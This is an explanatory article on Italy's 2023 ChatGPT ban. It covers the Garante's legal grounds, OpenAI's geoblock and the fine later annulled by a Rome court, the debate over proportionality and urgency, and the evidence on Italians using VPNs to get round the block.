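# Reactions to Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban: the criticism, the regulator's defence and the measured effects

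## What the Garante ordered, and what became of the case

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered the American company OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy to ChatGPT, the chatbot it had launched four months earlier, in what became known as Italy's ChatGPT ban. It restored access on 28 April after making changes the Garante had demanded. The order drew immediate criticism from Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, who called it disproportionate, and from lawyers, who disputed its urgency. Economists later used the four weeks without ChatGPT in a single country as a natural experiment. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the fine that resulted from the case, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

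### The regulator and the law

The Garante is a four-member board with a supporting office. Each chamber of the Italian parliament elects two members for a single seven-year term, and the four choose a president from among themselves. EU law forbids them to take instructions from anyone, including the government, so no minister could reverse the decision Salvini was attacking. In 2023 the president was Pasquale Stanzione, a law professor. The other members were Ginevra Cerrina Feroni (the vice-president), Agostino Ghiglia and Guido Scorza.

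The relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018 and also covers foreign companies that offer services to people there. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. Processing means nearly anything a company does with that data, from copying a web page with a name on it to printing that name in a chatbot's answer. Every use needs a legal basis from a fixed list. The relevant ones here are the person's consent, a contract with that person, and the company's "legitimate interest", which is valid only if the person's rights do not outweigh it. Companies must also tell people what they do with their data and keep the data accurate. An authority that finds a breach can restrict the processing temporarily or permanently.

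Under the EU's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a recognised base in the EU deals with one lead authority, that of the country where the base is, for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no such base in March 2023, so each national authority could proceed against it alone, and the Garante did.

### The order of 30 March

On 20 March, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations in place of their own. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI confirmed that names, e-mail addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of paying subscribers' credit cards could also have been visible to strangers. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) shows that the Garante mentioned this data breach when it announced its order. But the order itself, the Garante's *Register of Measures No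 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), does not mention the breach and refers only to "numerous media reports" about ChatGPT. The breach prompted the inquiry, but the restriction rested on other grounds. News reports tended to confuse the two.

One of the four grounds for the order was that the Garante found OpenAI gave no information to ChatGPT's users or to the people whose data it had collected. The second group is far larger than the first because it includes anyone whose name appears in the text OpenAI gathered, even people who have never used ChatGPT.

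The Garante also found no proper legal basis for collecting personal data and using it to train the algorithms behind ChatGPT. OpenAI later told the Garante that its training material came from the public internet, licensed collections, users and hired trainers.

The complaint about accuracy was more unusual. ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, and the Garante treated this as inaccurate processing of those people's data. Meyer (2023), in *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe's privacy*, called this a novel legal hurdle for generative AI, because such models regularly make things up. This complaint was also the hardest to fix, because false statements come from the way the model produces text, whereas a company can add a notice or an age check to a website in days.

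The remaining ground was that ChatGPT had no age check, although OpenAI's terms reserved it for people of 13 and over. The Garante held that younger children could therefore receive answers quite unsuited to their development. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the GDPR provisions involved: Articles 5 (basic principles, including accuracy), 6 (legal basis), 8 (children's consent), 13 (information) and 25 (data protection by design).

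The Garante's order covers each ground in a sentence or two and includes no example of a false statement about anyone. Stanzione issued it alone, under an internal rule that lets the president take a decision belonging to the board when the matter is too urgent to wait for a meeting. Such a decision loses all effect from the day of its adoption unless the board ratifies it at its next possible meeting, within thirty days. To justify the urgency, Stanzione quoted the rule and stated that the findings satisfied it, but he gave no separate reason why the board could not have met first.

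The board ratified the order on 8 April, after hearing from OpenAI. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, that its top managers spoke with the board by video on 5 April, and that in letters of 6 and 7 April it promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the restriction. So although one man had issued the order, all four board members had the chance to drop it nine days later, when they already had OpenAI's request.

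They upheld a "temporary limitation" of processing under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which covered everyone in Italy and was binding as soon as OpenAI received it. The Garante gave OpenAI twenty days to report what it had done about the order, which Meyer mistakenly reported as the deadline for complying. If OpenAI had defied the order, it could have been fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, and under Italian law whoever was responsible could have been imprisoned for three months to two years.

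The Garante ordered only OpenAI to stop processing data, and did not order anyone to block the website. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so shutting out Italy was the obvious way to obey, but the decision to do so was OpenAI's. The company imposed a geoblock (a refusal to serve internet addresses from one country) overnight. L'Unione Sarda's *ChatGpt is unreachable* describes what Italians saw when they tried the site, a page with a notice that the owner might have restricted access. OpenAI said at the same time that it believed it complied with the GDPR.

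The geoblock was an imperfect fit for the order. It stopped OpenAI from collecting new conversations from Italian IP addresses, except from people who disguised their location, as some soon did, but it didn't affect Italians' data in the model. Someone in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Milan and get a false answer, and Meyer noted that it was unclear whether the Garante wanted that to stop too.

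### The conditions for return

On 11 April the Garante ordered OpenAI to take nine measures, seven of them by 30 April. The restriction would lapse once OpenAI had carried out those seven because, according to the Garante's *ChatGPT* press release of 12 April, there would no longer be any urgency. The table lists each measure with what the Garante later recorded of OpenAI's response.

| What the Garante required | Due | What OpenAI reported |
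|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice on training, for users and non-users alike | 30 April | A privacy policy and help pages on training |
| Let people object to the use of data about them that came from third parties | 30 April | An online form for people in Europe, and an e-mail address |
| Let people correct false data about them, or erase it where correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Requests by form or e-mail; work on correction still going on |
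| Show users the notice before they register, or when they first return | 30 April | Links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages; a window for returning users |
| Stop relying on contract as the basis for training on users' data; choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Legitimate interest |
| If the choice is legitimate interest, let users object to training on their data | 30 April | An opt-out form |
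| Ask all users in Italy their age and turn minors away | 30 April | Date of birth for new users, with under-13s refused; 13- to 17-year-olds to confirm a parent's consent |
| Submit a plan for real age verification | 31 May, for use from 30 September | A list of options in May; in September, the choice of an outside firm, Yoti |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian mass media, with content agreed beforehand | 15 May | A newspaper interview and notices, a web page, a proposed video |

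The demand about contract had practical consequences. A company that relies on a contract is claiming that it needs the data to deliver what the user signed up for. A company that relies on legitimate interest must weigh its own purposes against the user's rights, and the user has a right to object, which is why that option came with an opt-out from training. The Garante expressly kept its power to examine OpenAI's choice later.

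The Garante let ChatGPT return even though OpenAI had done less than it asked in two respects. OpenAI offered no working way to correct false statements. Users could only submit requests and possibly have the information erased, which the Garante had allowed where correction was impossible. The Garante had also asked for an age gate that excluded all minors by their declared age, but OpenAI admitted teenagers who declared that a parent agreed. Both versions of the gate depended on users telling the truth.

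On 28 April, OpenAI said of its Italian users, "We are excited to welcome them back" (quoted in Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*). Several of the changes also applied outside Italy. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI gave all its European users the form for keeping their chats out of the training data.

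The measures with later deadlines went less smoothly. On 15 May OpenAI pointed to an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in *La Repubblica*, and to notices in that paper and *La Stampa*. Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages, but the Garante thought they were unlikely to reach enough people and refused to let its logo be used. In September OpenAI said that Yoti would check users' ages from an identity document or estimate them from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years for the estimates.

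### The fine, and the court that annulled it

In April 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, set up a task force on ChatGPT. The task force's report of May 2024 contained only "preliminary views", according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and as of March 2026 no authority besides the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

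The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024. It adopted its decision, no. 755, on 2 November and made it public on 20 December. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the €15 million fine that day. OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

The infringements behind the fine differed somewhat from those in the emergency order of March 2023. The Garante added two: OpenAI had failed to report the breach of 20 March to it, and had failed to run the campaign ordered in April 2023. It kept the lack of age checks and narrowed two other findings. It now found shortcomings in the privacy policy, whereas in the order it had found no information at all. It had also found no legal basis for training, but now found only that OpenAI had not proved it had identified one before training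 began. The decision did not include false statements about people among the infringements.

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds to the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the city's ordinary civil court. Filing the appeal suspended the campaign, and in March 2025 the judge also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full sum. On 18 March 2026 the judge annulled the whole decision over competence, meaning which authority had the power to decide.

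OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban. On 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and became the lead authority. The Garante replied that this did not affect infringements that had ended by then. It had kept those cases and sent Ireland the file on the infringements it regarded as ongoing.

The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma rejected that division. The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that acquires an EU base while a case is pending, so the judge turned to a non-binding 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been issued, and the Garante issued its decision more than eight months too late. The Garante cited a passage saying the problem "mainly" concerns continuing infringements,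 but the judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". A court must also settle who has the authority to decide a case before it examines the facts, and the Garante's test would have made that authority depend on the facts. The judge added that other national authorities had passed their own files on OpenAI to Ireland.

That settled the appeal, and the judge did not examine the other nine grounds. They included all the substantive ones: whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether its privacy policy was adequate, whether it had to verify ages, and whether €15 million was too much. The judge also did not rule on the orders of March and April 2023, which appear in the judgment only as background. The reasoning does not apply to them either, because Ireland became the lead authority ten months after the ban ended.

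Lawyers disagree about what happens to the alleged infringements now. The law firm ADVANT Nctm writes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the case has passed to the Irish regulator, which will presumably take it up. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no establishment anywhere in the EU at the time of the conduct in question. If they are right, the judgment has taken the case from Italy without giving it to another regulator, and a company under investigation could escape pending fines by opening an office in time. The 2019 opinion supports the law firm's view, because it provides for the case to continue before the new lead authority. But the judge did not examine whether that applies to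 conduct that ended before the company had an establishment in the EU, and Christakis and Monga suggest that the question may be one for the EU's Court of Justice.

The Garante could appeal, but Digital Policy Alert's running timeline of the case, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), listed no appeal as of 21 November 2026, and its last entry was the annulment.

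## What critics said, and how the Garante answered

In April 2023, people were arguing about whether the Garante should have stopped ChatGPT at all. Computer Weekly's *Italy's ChatGPT ban* described AI and privacy experts as divided over whether the ban was a sensible precaution or a massive overreaction. The two sides often addressed different questions. Most critics objected to the measure the Garante had chosen, while the Garante and its supporters mostly answered that OpenAI had broken the law, which could be true even if the ban was an overreaction.

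### Disproportion and hypocrisy

Salvini, the transport minister and leader of the right-wing League party, posted his criticism on Sunday 2 April. According to iTnews Asia's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*, he called the decision disproportionate and hypocritical, because "privacy issues concern practically all online services". He accepted that new technology needs regulating, but wanted regulators and legislators to do it through international cooperation and without blocking anything. Wanted in Rome's *Italy bans ChatGPT temporarily over privacy concerns* gives his words on hypocrisy as the milder "We must not be hypocrites", and adds his remark that there were "dozens" of other AI services.

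On 4 April he told the Foreign Press Association in Rome that only one EU country out of 27 had made this choice. Futurism quotes him as saying that either the other 26 were distracted, tolerant and uninterested, or there had been "too much zeal". He also said he respected the regulator's independence, WMBD Radio reported.

The Garante declined to comment on Salvini's post, so the best answer to the charge of hypocrisy is its record, which shows that ChatGPT was not its only target. Pollina and Mukherjee report in *Exclusive-Italy watchdog to review other AI systems after ChatGPT brief ban* that the Garante had already banned the chatbot company Replika, fined the facial recognition firm Clearview AI and restricted TikTok. Agostino Ghiglia, one of its four board members, told them after the ban that it would review other generative AI applications and was looking for three AI advisers.

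A narrower version of Salvini's complaint is easier to defend. Regulators usually let a service run while they investigate it. A complaint filed in May 2018, on the day the GDPR took effect, challenged the legal basis on which Facebook and Instagram used people's data. It took nearly five years to result in a fine, and both services stayed online throughout. Ghiglia's account also suggests that chance plays a large part in which cases the Garante picks. He said that board members often learn of possible breaches because they "simply explore" new digital tools when they come out. With 144 staff, most of them trained in law, the Garante was likely to reach a famous product well before an obscure one with worse data practices.

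In his argument about the other 26 countries, Salvini ignored how new ChatGPT was. Reuters' *Italy's ChatGPT ban attracts EU privacy regulators* (2023) reported on 3 April that other European countries were studying whether chatbots needed harsher measures and whether to coordinate them. Decode39's *ChatGPT ban* reported that France, Ireland, Germany and Japan were studying the Italian case. Canada had opened its own investigation. But none of the other 26 countries imposed a ban, although they had less reason to once OpenAI had changed its practices for users across Europe.

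A contributor to the University of Verona's Univr Magazine reversed Salvini's point. The writer, who lived in France and used such AI tools, found it stranger that other EU countries had not followed Italy, since the Garante had "simply applied" the GDPR. The article credits Italy with giving an independent authority the power to suspend unlawful activity, but every EU data protection authority has that power under the same article of the GDPR. The others did not use it, so the Garante must have exercised judgement as well as applied a rule.

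Other defenders also argued that the Garante had to apply the law. A commentary in Social Europe held that the GDPR "clearly mandated" the issues the Garante raised, and the jurist Vitalba Azzollini wrote in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* that applying the law is not optional for an administrative authority. She compared the hostility to that of March 2020, when people dismissed the Garante's objections to some contact-tracing schemes as a fixation. Azzollini is right that the Garante could not ignore a breach, but its duty to act does not show that it had to impose a ban. The GDPR also lets an authority demand information, issue a warning or order a company to comply by a set date, as the Garante did on 11 April.

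The most careful version of the objection came from two law scholars, Oreste Pollicino and Giovanni De Gregorio. *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT* (Pollicino and De Gregorio, 2023) argues that a general ban does not balance the constitutional interests at stake, and that the order does not mention how it took account of any interest besides data protection, such as people's freedom to use ChatGPT. Stanzione defended the order in an interview with the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. According to the summary in *Intelligenza artificiale possiamo essere protagonisti* (de Bortoli, 2023), he said that OpenAI had not properly informed users about the use of their profiles, and that minors needed protection. Both points were already grounds of the order, and they are reasons for acting against OpenAI, but they do not address whether the ban balanced data protection against other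 interests.

Opposition politicians were less direct than Salvini. After the order, councillors of the centre-left Democratic Party in Lombardy filed two bills, a regional bill to regulate ChatGPT that ChatGPT itself had written and one they had written themselves on liability, privacy and the disclosure of sources. ChatGPT's main proposal was an observatory. Blitz Quotidiano reports that one of the councillors, Samuele Astuti, called the exercise a provocation meant to start a debate, and that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament from the same party, joined remotely to talk about the EU's planned AI law. Neither took a side on the ban in the remarks the newspaper reported.

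That reticence annoyed some of the Garante's supporters on the left. In *La solitudine del Garante* ("The loneliness of the Garante"), Mezza (2023) complained that the Democratic Party had left digital citizenship out of its new founding principles, and that the trade union confederation CGIL had held a congress without discussing how AI affects work.

### Who switched ChatGPT off

Several defenders of the Garante answered the charge that it had acted disproportionately by denying that it had banned anything. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2023), in *ChatGPT banned over data privacy*, pointed out that ChatGPT still worked in Italy on 31 March until the evening, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it would stop. Altman said he was deferring to the Italian "government", which had nothing to do with the decision. Casilli thought OpenAI still had time to fix the problems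 and had presumably pulled the service to win public sympathy and make the Garante back down.

He compared this with what happened in 1984, when Silvio Berlusconi was illegally broadcasting three national television networks through local stations and judges in a few cities intervened. Berlusconi could have kept broadcasting locally, but he shut the networks down. Viewers protested in the streets, and the government rushed through decrees that legalised his system.

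The comparison fails on an important point, because Berlusconi had a lawful way to carry on, while OpenAI had to stop processing Italian users' messages at once. The twenty days that Casilli mentions were only for reporting back. Mezza went further than Casilli and wrote that the Garante had no coercive powers and had merely set a deadline for OpenAI to state its intentions. That is wrong, because defying the order could lead to fines and prison terms. OpenAI did carry out the block, but it is rather unfair to suggest that it could easily have avoided doing so.

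Azzollini agreed that the Garante had not ordered a block, but she did not accuse OpenAI of a manoeuvre. She argued that the company could in principle have kept the service running without the data of people in Italy, and that its failure to do so suggested its system could not separate one group's data from the rest. If so, OpenAI could not separate one person's data either, and the GDPR entitles everyone to have their data corrected, erased or restricted. The block would then be a sign of the breach the Garante suspected. Azzollini was inferring this from the outside, and OpenAI also had a simpler reason to block Italy, because serving users there meant processing their conversations. But her conclusion about the model fits the Garante's decision later in April to accept erasure where correction was technically impossible.

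### Harm to business and innovation

Salvini also told the foreign press that ChatGPT was "a work tool" for many young people, companies and start-ups, and that without it Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe. In ITPro's *Italy's ChatGPT ban branded an "overreaction" by experts*, Andy Patel of the security firm WithSecure said Italy had cut off access to perhaps the most important tool available to his generation. He said companies should tell their employees not to paste confidential material into ChatGPT, but that this was a matter for each company, not the state. Michael Covington of the software firm Jamf saw some value in a pause, but preferred to educate users about privacy and give them more control over what they share.

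Patel and Covington were responding to a concern about company secrets, which the Garante's order did not address. Advice about what to type into ChatGPT also does not help people who have never used it but whose information is in its training data.

Erick Galinkin of the security firm Rapid7 expected bans to make AI companies more secretive and to concentrate power in the few that can afford to train large models. He wanted companies to be open about which data they collect, how they collect it and how they train their models. The Garante sought a modest version of this openness when it told OpenAI to publish a notice on training, so Galinkin disagreed with its method rather than its goal. The privacy lawyer Will Richmond-Coggan, whom ITPro also interviewed, took the order more calmly, seeing it as a chance for OpenAI to show that it had gathered its data in a way compatible with the GDPR.

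Ferruccio de Bortoli, a former editor of *Corriere della Sera*, worried about Italy's reputation. Four days before ChatGPT came back, he argued that a country that stops innovation ends up having to endure it, while one that embraces it can regulate the bad effects and play some part in it. He wrote that the ban, reported around the world, and the government's campaign against synthetic meat had given foreign investors the mistaken impression that Italy was hostile to science. He called the protection of minors understandable, and his objection did not depend on the order's findings being wrong.

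The Garante gave its main public answer on 6 April, the day after its video meeting with OpenAI. Decode39 quotes its statement that the action "was in no way meant to hamper the development of AI and technological innovation", and Finyear's *ChatGPT maker to propose remedies over Italian ban* also reports that the Garante did not intend to put a brake on AI. Elon Musk and others had called for a moratorium on advanced AI in an open letter a few days before the order, and Scudiero (2023) remarked in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante* that Stanzione had in effect granted Musk's request. The Garante's statement rejected that reading, and there is good reason to believe it, since the Garante let ChatGPT return within weeks on conditions about privacy and age.

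But Salvini, Patel and de Bortoli were complaining about the ban's effects, and a regulator can harm businesses without meaning to. The statement contained no estimate of the harm to Italian users and firms, and no reason for thinking it justified.

Guido Scorza, a board member whose later resignation was reported by Il Sole 24 Ore, came closer to addressing the objection. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Scorza* reports that, speaking in a personal capacity at a 2024 conference, he acknowledged that the ban had been unpopular with Italian consumers, said that acting as fast as possible on AI sometimes means making mistakes, and described doing business and innovating as fundamental rights. He did not say that the March 2023 order was one of the mistakes. But by calling business and innovation rights, he accepted that a regulator should weigh them, which Pollicino and De Gregorio had found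 the order failed to do.

### The missing reasons for urgency

The law firm Reed Smith (2023) found the order "not very detailed" and regretted that it contained so little reasoning. On 2 April, a lawyer wrote on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, that the order did not state the reasons for its extraordinary urgency and that nobody knew them. Antonio (2023), a contributor who gave only a first name, suggested that the reason was probably the data breach of 20 March.

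It is reasonable to guess that the breach prompted the Garante to act, but it is a weak justification for acting without delay. Stanzione left the breach out of the order, and none of the nine measures the Garante later demanded concerned the security of people's conversations. If the risk of another leak had made the order urgent, one would expect at least one measure to address that risk.

Maurizio Borghi, a law professor at the University of Turin, offered a better argument on the same list. He combined two of the Garante's findings, that OpenAI was using the personal data of millions of people without a legal basis and that its system regularly produced false information about them. In his view, the falsehoods categorically ruled out "legitimate interest" as a legal basis, and the resulting breach was serious enough to justify an urgent order. Azzollini similarly wrote that a company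 cannot rely on legitimate interest if it harms the people concerned, and that false statements harm them.

Replying to Borghi, the computer scientist Stefano Zacchiroli (2023) wrote that ChatGPT obviously talks nonsense about living people, but asked whether the Garante could close a website he had published if it were full of such nonsense. As a non-lawyer, he supposed that he would at most face a defamation suit. Azzollini's article contains a partial answer in a passage about search engines. Someone using a search engine can look at the sources and judge them, and the operator can remove a false result on request, whereas ChatGPT gives a finished answer whose sources were lost in training. This explains why a chatbot's errors may be harder to correct than a website's, but not why the Garante had to act that week.

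The Garante took a less strict position than Borghi. On 11 April it let OpenAI choose legitimate interest as its legal basis, subject to later examination. It very probably would not have allowed this if it had thought that the false statements ruled that basis out.

Ghiglia gave Pollina and Mukherjee the board's explanation: "We explored ChatGPT and realised it was not compliant". He said the Garante "decided to act swiftly" because any new law on AI would take years to come into force. That is a reason to use the GDPR instead of waiting for the EU's AI law. But the GDPR had already been in force for almost five years, and his answer does not explain why Stanzione could not have called a board meeting or written to OpenAI first.

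Pollicino and De Gregorio argued that involving the other board members sooner might have improved the decision, and that a preliminary exchange with OpenAI could have avoided a ban altogether. The board ratified the order on 8 April, which largely answers the first point. On the second, Azzollini argued that an authority must protect people's rights before it starts a dialogue. Within a week of the order, Altman, two of OpenAI's lawyers and its head of public policy were on a video call with the whole board, and the company promised a written list of measures for the next day. Perhaps a letter with a short deadline would have got OpenAI's attention as quickly, but the Garante never tried one, so neither its defenders nor its critics can show whether the ban was necessary.

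### Acting alone

Pollicino and De Gregorio also warned that EU regulation could fragment if national authorities acted separately. Scudiero wrote in the newspaper *Il Foglio* on 1 April that this could happen because OpenAI had no base in the EU, which left the authorities of all 27 countries free to follow Italy's example without coordinating. He hoped they would not, because he thought a common response was better for a problem that crosses borders.

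Salvini also objected that Italy had acted alone, but he took the silence of the other 26 EU countries as evidence that Italy was wrong. Scudiero and the two academics could accept all of the Garante's concerns and still want Europe to deal with them together. The Garante could reply that the law allowed it to act alone and that somebody had to go first. The European task force on ChatGPT followed within weeks, which suggests that the ban pushed other authorities to coordinate, though the task force produced only preliminary views. Vincenzo Zeno-Zencovich, a law professor, expected more, telling Decode39 that other countries might soon follow Italy because the same data protection rules applied across the EU.

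On whether the ban worked, Pollicino and De Gregorio cited reports of a surge in downloads of VPNs (virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country). These reports are evidence against the ban as a way of keeping Italians off ChatGPT, but they matter less if the aim was to make OpenAI change its practices, because OpenAI negotiated whether or not Italians were getting round the block.

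In an academic article, Megale blames the law more than the regulator, arguing that the GDPR is obsolete and partly responsible for making the Garante's measures ineffective, and that the EU's proposed AI law was too rigid to solve the problem. Azzollini replied to arguments of this kind that an authority cannot suspend a law on the grounds that it is outdated. That is a good answer to critics who wanted the Garante to hold back, but Megale's criticism is mostly a matter for legislators. Mezza supported what the Garante had done but thought the task was beyond a single country's data protection office. He wanted the Garante's principle to apply to search engines and social networks as well, and journalists, doctors, lawyers, universities and public bodies to negotiate the terms on which they use AI systems.

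### Age checks that need more data

Scudiero also criticised the demand that OpenAI verify its users' ages. He wrote that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to do this online, and cited the Garante's own dealings with TikTok as evidence. The Garante had imposed a similar block on TikTok in early 2021 and lifted it after the company promised stronger checks. In a press release at the time, the Garante said that TikTok had committed to considering the use of artificial intelligence to identify children under 13.

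Scudiero called this a paradox. To tell children from adults by their behaviour, a company has to monitor what its users do, build a statistical model of how children behave, and automatically compare each user with it. So the Garante was objecting to how an AI company collected personal data while pushing it to collect more and process it with more AI. Such a system can also misjudge people's ages. Scudiero called for a delicate balance between keeping children out and avoiding an excessive accumulation of data.

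The Garante postponed the problem. In April it accepted self-declared ages, which require little data but stop few determined children. Yoti's method, which OpenAI chose in September, differs from the one Scudiero had described, but his prediction was right, because users now had to hand over a document or a picture of their face to prove their age to ChatGPT.

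## How Italians got round the block

OpenAI blocked connections from Italy by checking each visitor's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and can be used to look up its country. The block also applied to foreigners using Italian connections, such as a Parisian on a Milan hotel's wifi. Italians could get round it with a VPN, which sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the website receives that server's address instead of the user's. Someone in Milan could therefore use ChatGPT by connecting through a server in Paris.

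TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* described OpenAI's block as "a basic geoblock". A company can build a tighter one, for instance by refusing addresses that belong to VPN sellers. OpenAI's block may have gone slightly further than a basic geoblock, because AtlasVPN, a VPN seller, warned that accounts opened in Italy might not work even from a foreign address.

On the Nexa mailing list, someone asked whether Italians who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT were breaking the law. The Garante's order bound only OpenAI, so they were not violating it. Antonio replied with a list of countries that ban or restrict VPNs, which included Belarus, China and Russia but not Italy. He also suggested trying Poe, a service from the question-and-answer site Quora, instead of a VPN. Poe offered several chatbots, including ChatGPT, OpenAI's newer GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

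Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that runs on OpenAI's technology. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) note in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* that the ban did not affect it. They also list Claude and Google's Bard as still accessible, though including Bard is probably a mistake, since Google had opened it only in the United States and Britain by then. Italians had lost OpenAI's own chatbot website but could still use its models through other companies' products.

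### The 400 per cent

The best-known evidence that Italians evaded the block is AtlasVPN's figure of a 400 per cent increase in VPN downloads. S News' *400% increase in VPN downloads in Italy after ChatGPT block* reproduces the company's statement almost in full. AtlasVPN estimated that Italians installed ten leading VPN apps a combined total of about 4,213 times a day in March 2023, and compared that average with installs on four days around the start of the block. The install numbers below are calculated from its percentages.

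| Day | Above the March average | Installs | Extra installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 31 March | 121% | 9,300 | 5,100 |
| Saturday 1 April | 404% | 21,200 | 17,000 |
| Sunday 2 April | 359% | 19,300 | 15,100 |
| Monday 3 April | 270% | 15,600 | 11,400 |
| Total | | 65,400 | 48,600 |

The 400 per cent increase was for a single Saturday, when VPN installs were about five times the March average. Friday's figure is a little odd because, as Casilli pointed out, ChatGPT still worked until that evening. Either people installed VPNs before they needed them, or they rushed to install them that night.

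The extra installs were a large percentage increase but a small number compared with ChatGPT's users in Italy. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly active users there in March 2023, according to the Garante's 2024 decision. Even if each of the 48,600 extra installs was by a different person who went on to use ChatGPT, those people would equal only 2.7 per cent of that number.

The true share of users who evaded the block could be a good deal higher than 2.7 per cent. AtlasVPN counted installs of only ten apps, over the first four days of a four-week block. Its count also leaves out everyone who already had a VPN, and Italians had installed about 130,000 of these apps in March alone, at 4,213 a day. Many of the 1.8 million would not have opened ChatGPT in any given four days, even without a block. On the other hand, people who try two or three apps before finding one that works inflate the figure,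 as do those who install one and never use it. The figure is therefore a guide to the scale of the surge but a poor estimate of how many people evaded the block.

AtlasVPN started the confusion about its figure with a statement that went from a surge in "VPN downloads" to "a staggering 400% increase in usage" within one sentence. TechRadar then reported a 400 per cent increase in "VPN traffic coming from Italy", which would mean Italians were sending five times as much data through VPNs, but AtlasVPN's figures include no measure of traffic.

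AtlasVPN also reported that Italian interest in the word "VPN" on Google Trends, a public index of Google searches, rose from 14 to 100 on 1 April. It called this a 600 per cent increase, which is about right, since 100 is roughly seven times 14. TechRadar wrote that Italians were looking for the word "600 times more", which overstates the rise by a factor of more than eighty. Landian News put the index's usual level at 20 and so calculated a 400 per cent increase, which is unrelated to AtlasVPN's 400 per cent figure for installs.

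Gizmodo's *Italy Flocks to VPNs Amidst ChatGPT Ban* reproduces Google's explanation that a score of 100 on the index marks a term's peak popularity in the chosen place and period, and 50 means half of that. The busiest day in any chart therefore always scores 100, so the index does not show how many people searched.

A second VPN seller, PureVPN, supplied even weaker evidence. Tom's Guide reported that the company had registered "an unusual rise in traffic on its website" from Italy, but gave no number. gHacks' *Italy's ChatGPT ban fails to deter users due to VPNs* presented this rise as evidence that VPN apps had gained "a vast amount of new users", though visitors to the website did not necessarily become users.

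At least one outlet seems to have printed AtlasVPN's statement without reading it. Silicon Scotland's *VPN downloads in Italy skyrocket by 400% after ChatGPT block* introduces the company's remarks on internet freedom as thoughts on "Apple overtaking Samsung as the most popular smartphone".

VPN sellers have a commercial interest in publicising surges like this one. Fortune (2022) reported that AtlasVPN's downloads in Russia rose by 10,000 per cent on the day the Russian government announced a ban on Instagram, and quoted the company's marketing chief on its "record day". The Italian estimate may still be accurate, but the sellers' interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell VPNs.

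### Searches and Tor

That evidence comes from an earlier paper by the same two economists, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). They compared what Italians did in the first week of April with what they would probably have done if ChatGPT had stayed available, which they estimated from other countries using a method called synthetic control.

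In its basic form, the researcher looks for a weighted mix of unaffected countries (half Spain, a third France and a sixth Austria, say) whose figures closely tracked Italy's before the ban. After the ban, the mix stands in for an Italy that never had one. The effect on any day is then

effect = actual figure for Italy − figure for the synthetic Italy.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used a generalised version of the synthetic control method, published by the political scientist Yiqing Xu in 2017. It first estimates the ups and downs that the unaffected countries have in common, instead of directly choosing a weight for each country. It then uses the days before the ban to estimate how strongly Italy follows each of these patterns, and from that forecasts what would have happened in Italy without the ban. If something else happened only in Italy at the same time, the method can mislead, because it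 attributes the whole gap between the forecast and the actual outcome to the ban.

Their data covered 25 EU countries from 13 March to 7 April 2023. They dropped weekends because they were mainly interested in the ban's effect on work. Their estimates therefore leave out the two busiest days in AtlasVPN's figures.

On Monday 3 April, the Google Trends index for VPN searches was 52.2 points higher in Italy than the method predicted. Over the working week, it was 20.6 points higher on average. These are points on Google's scale, which runs up to the term's own peak. Kreitmeir and Raschky call them percentage points in the "share" of searches, but the Monday figure doesn't mean that half of all Italian searches were about VPNs. The rise is still good evidence that the ban made Italians look for VPNs, because the comparison removes any increase that was happening across Europe anyway.

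The effect on searches faded over the following three days. Kreitmeir and Raschky take this as a sign that people had found a way back to ChatGPT and stopped looking, but people who gave up would have stopped looking too. The economists also warn that searches may reveal only "stated" preferences, meaning what people showed an interest in rather than what they did.

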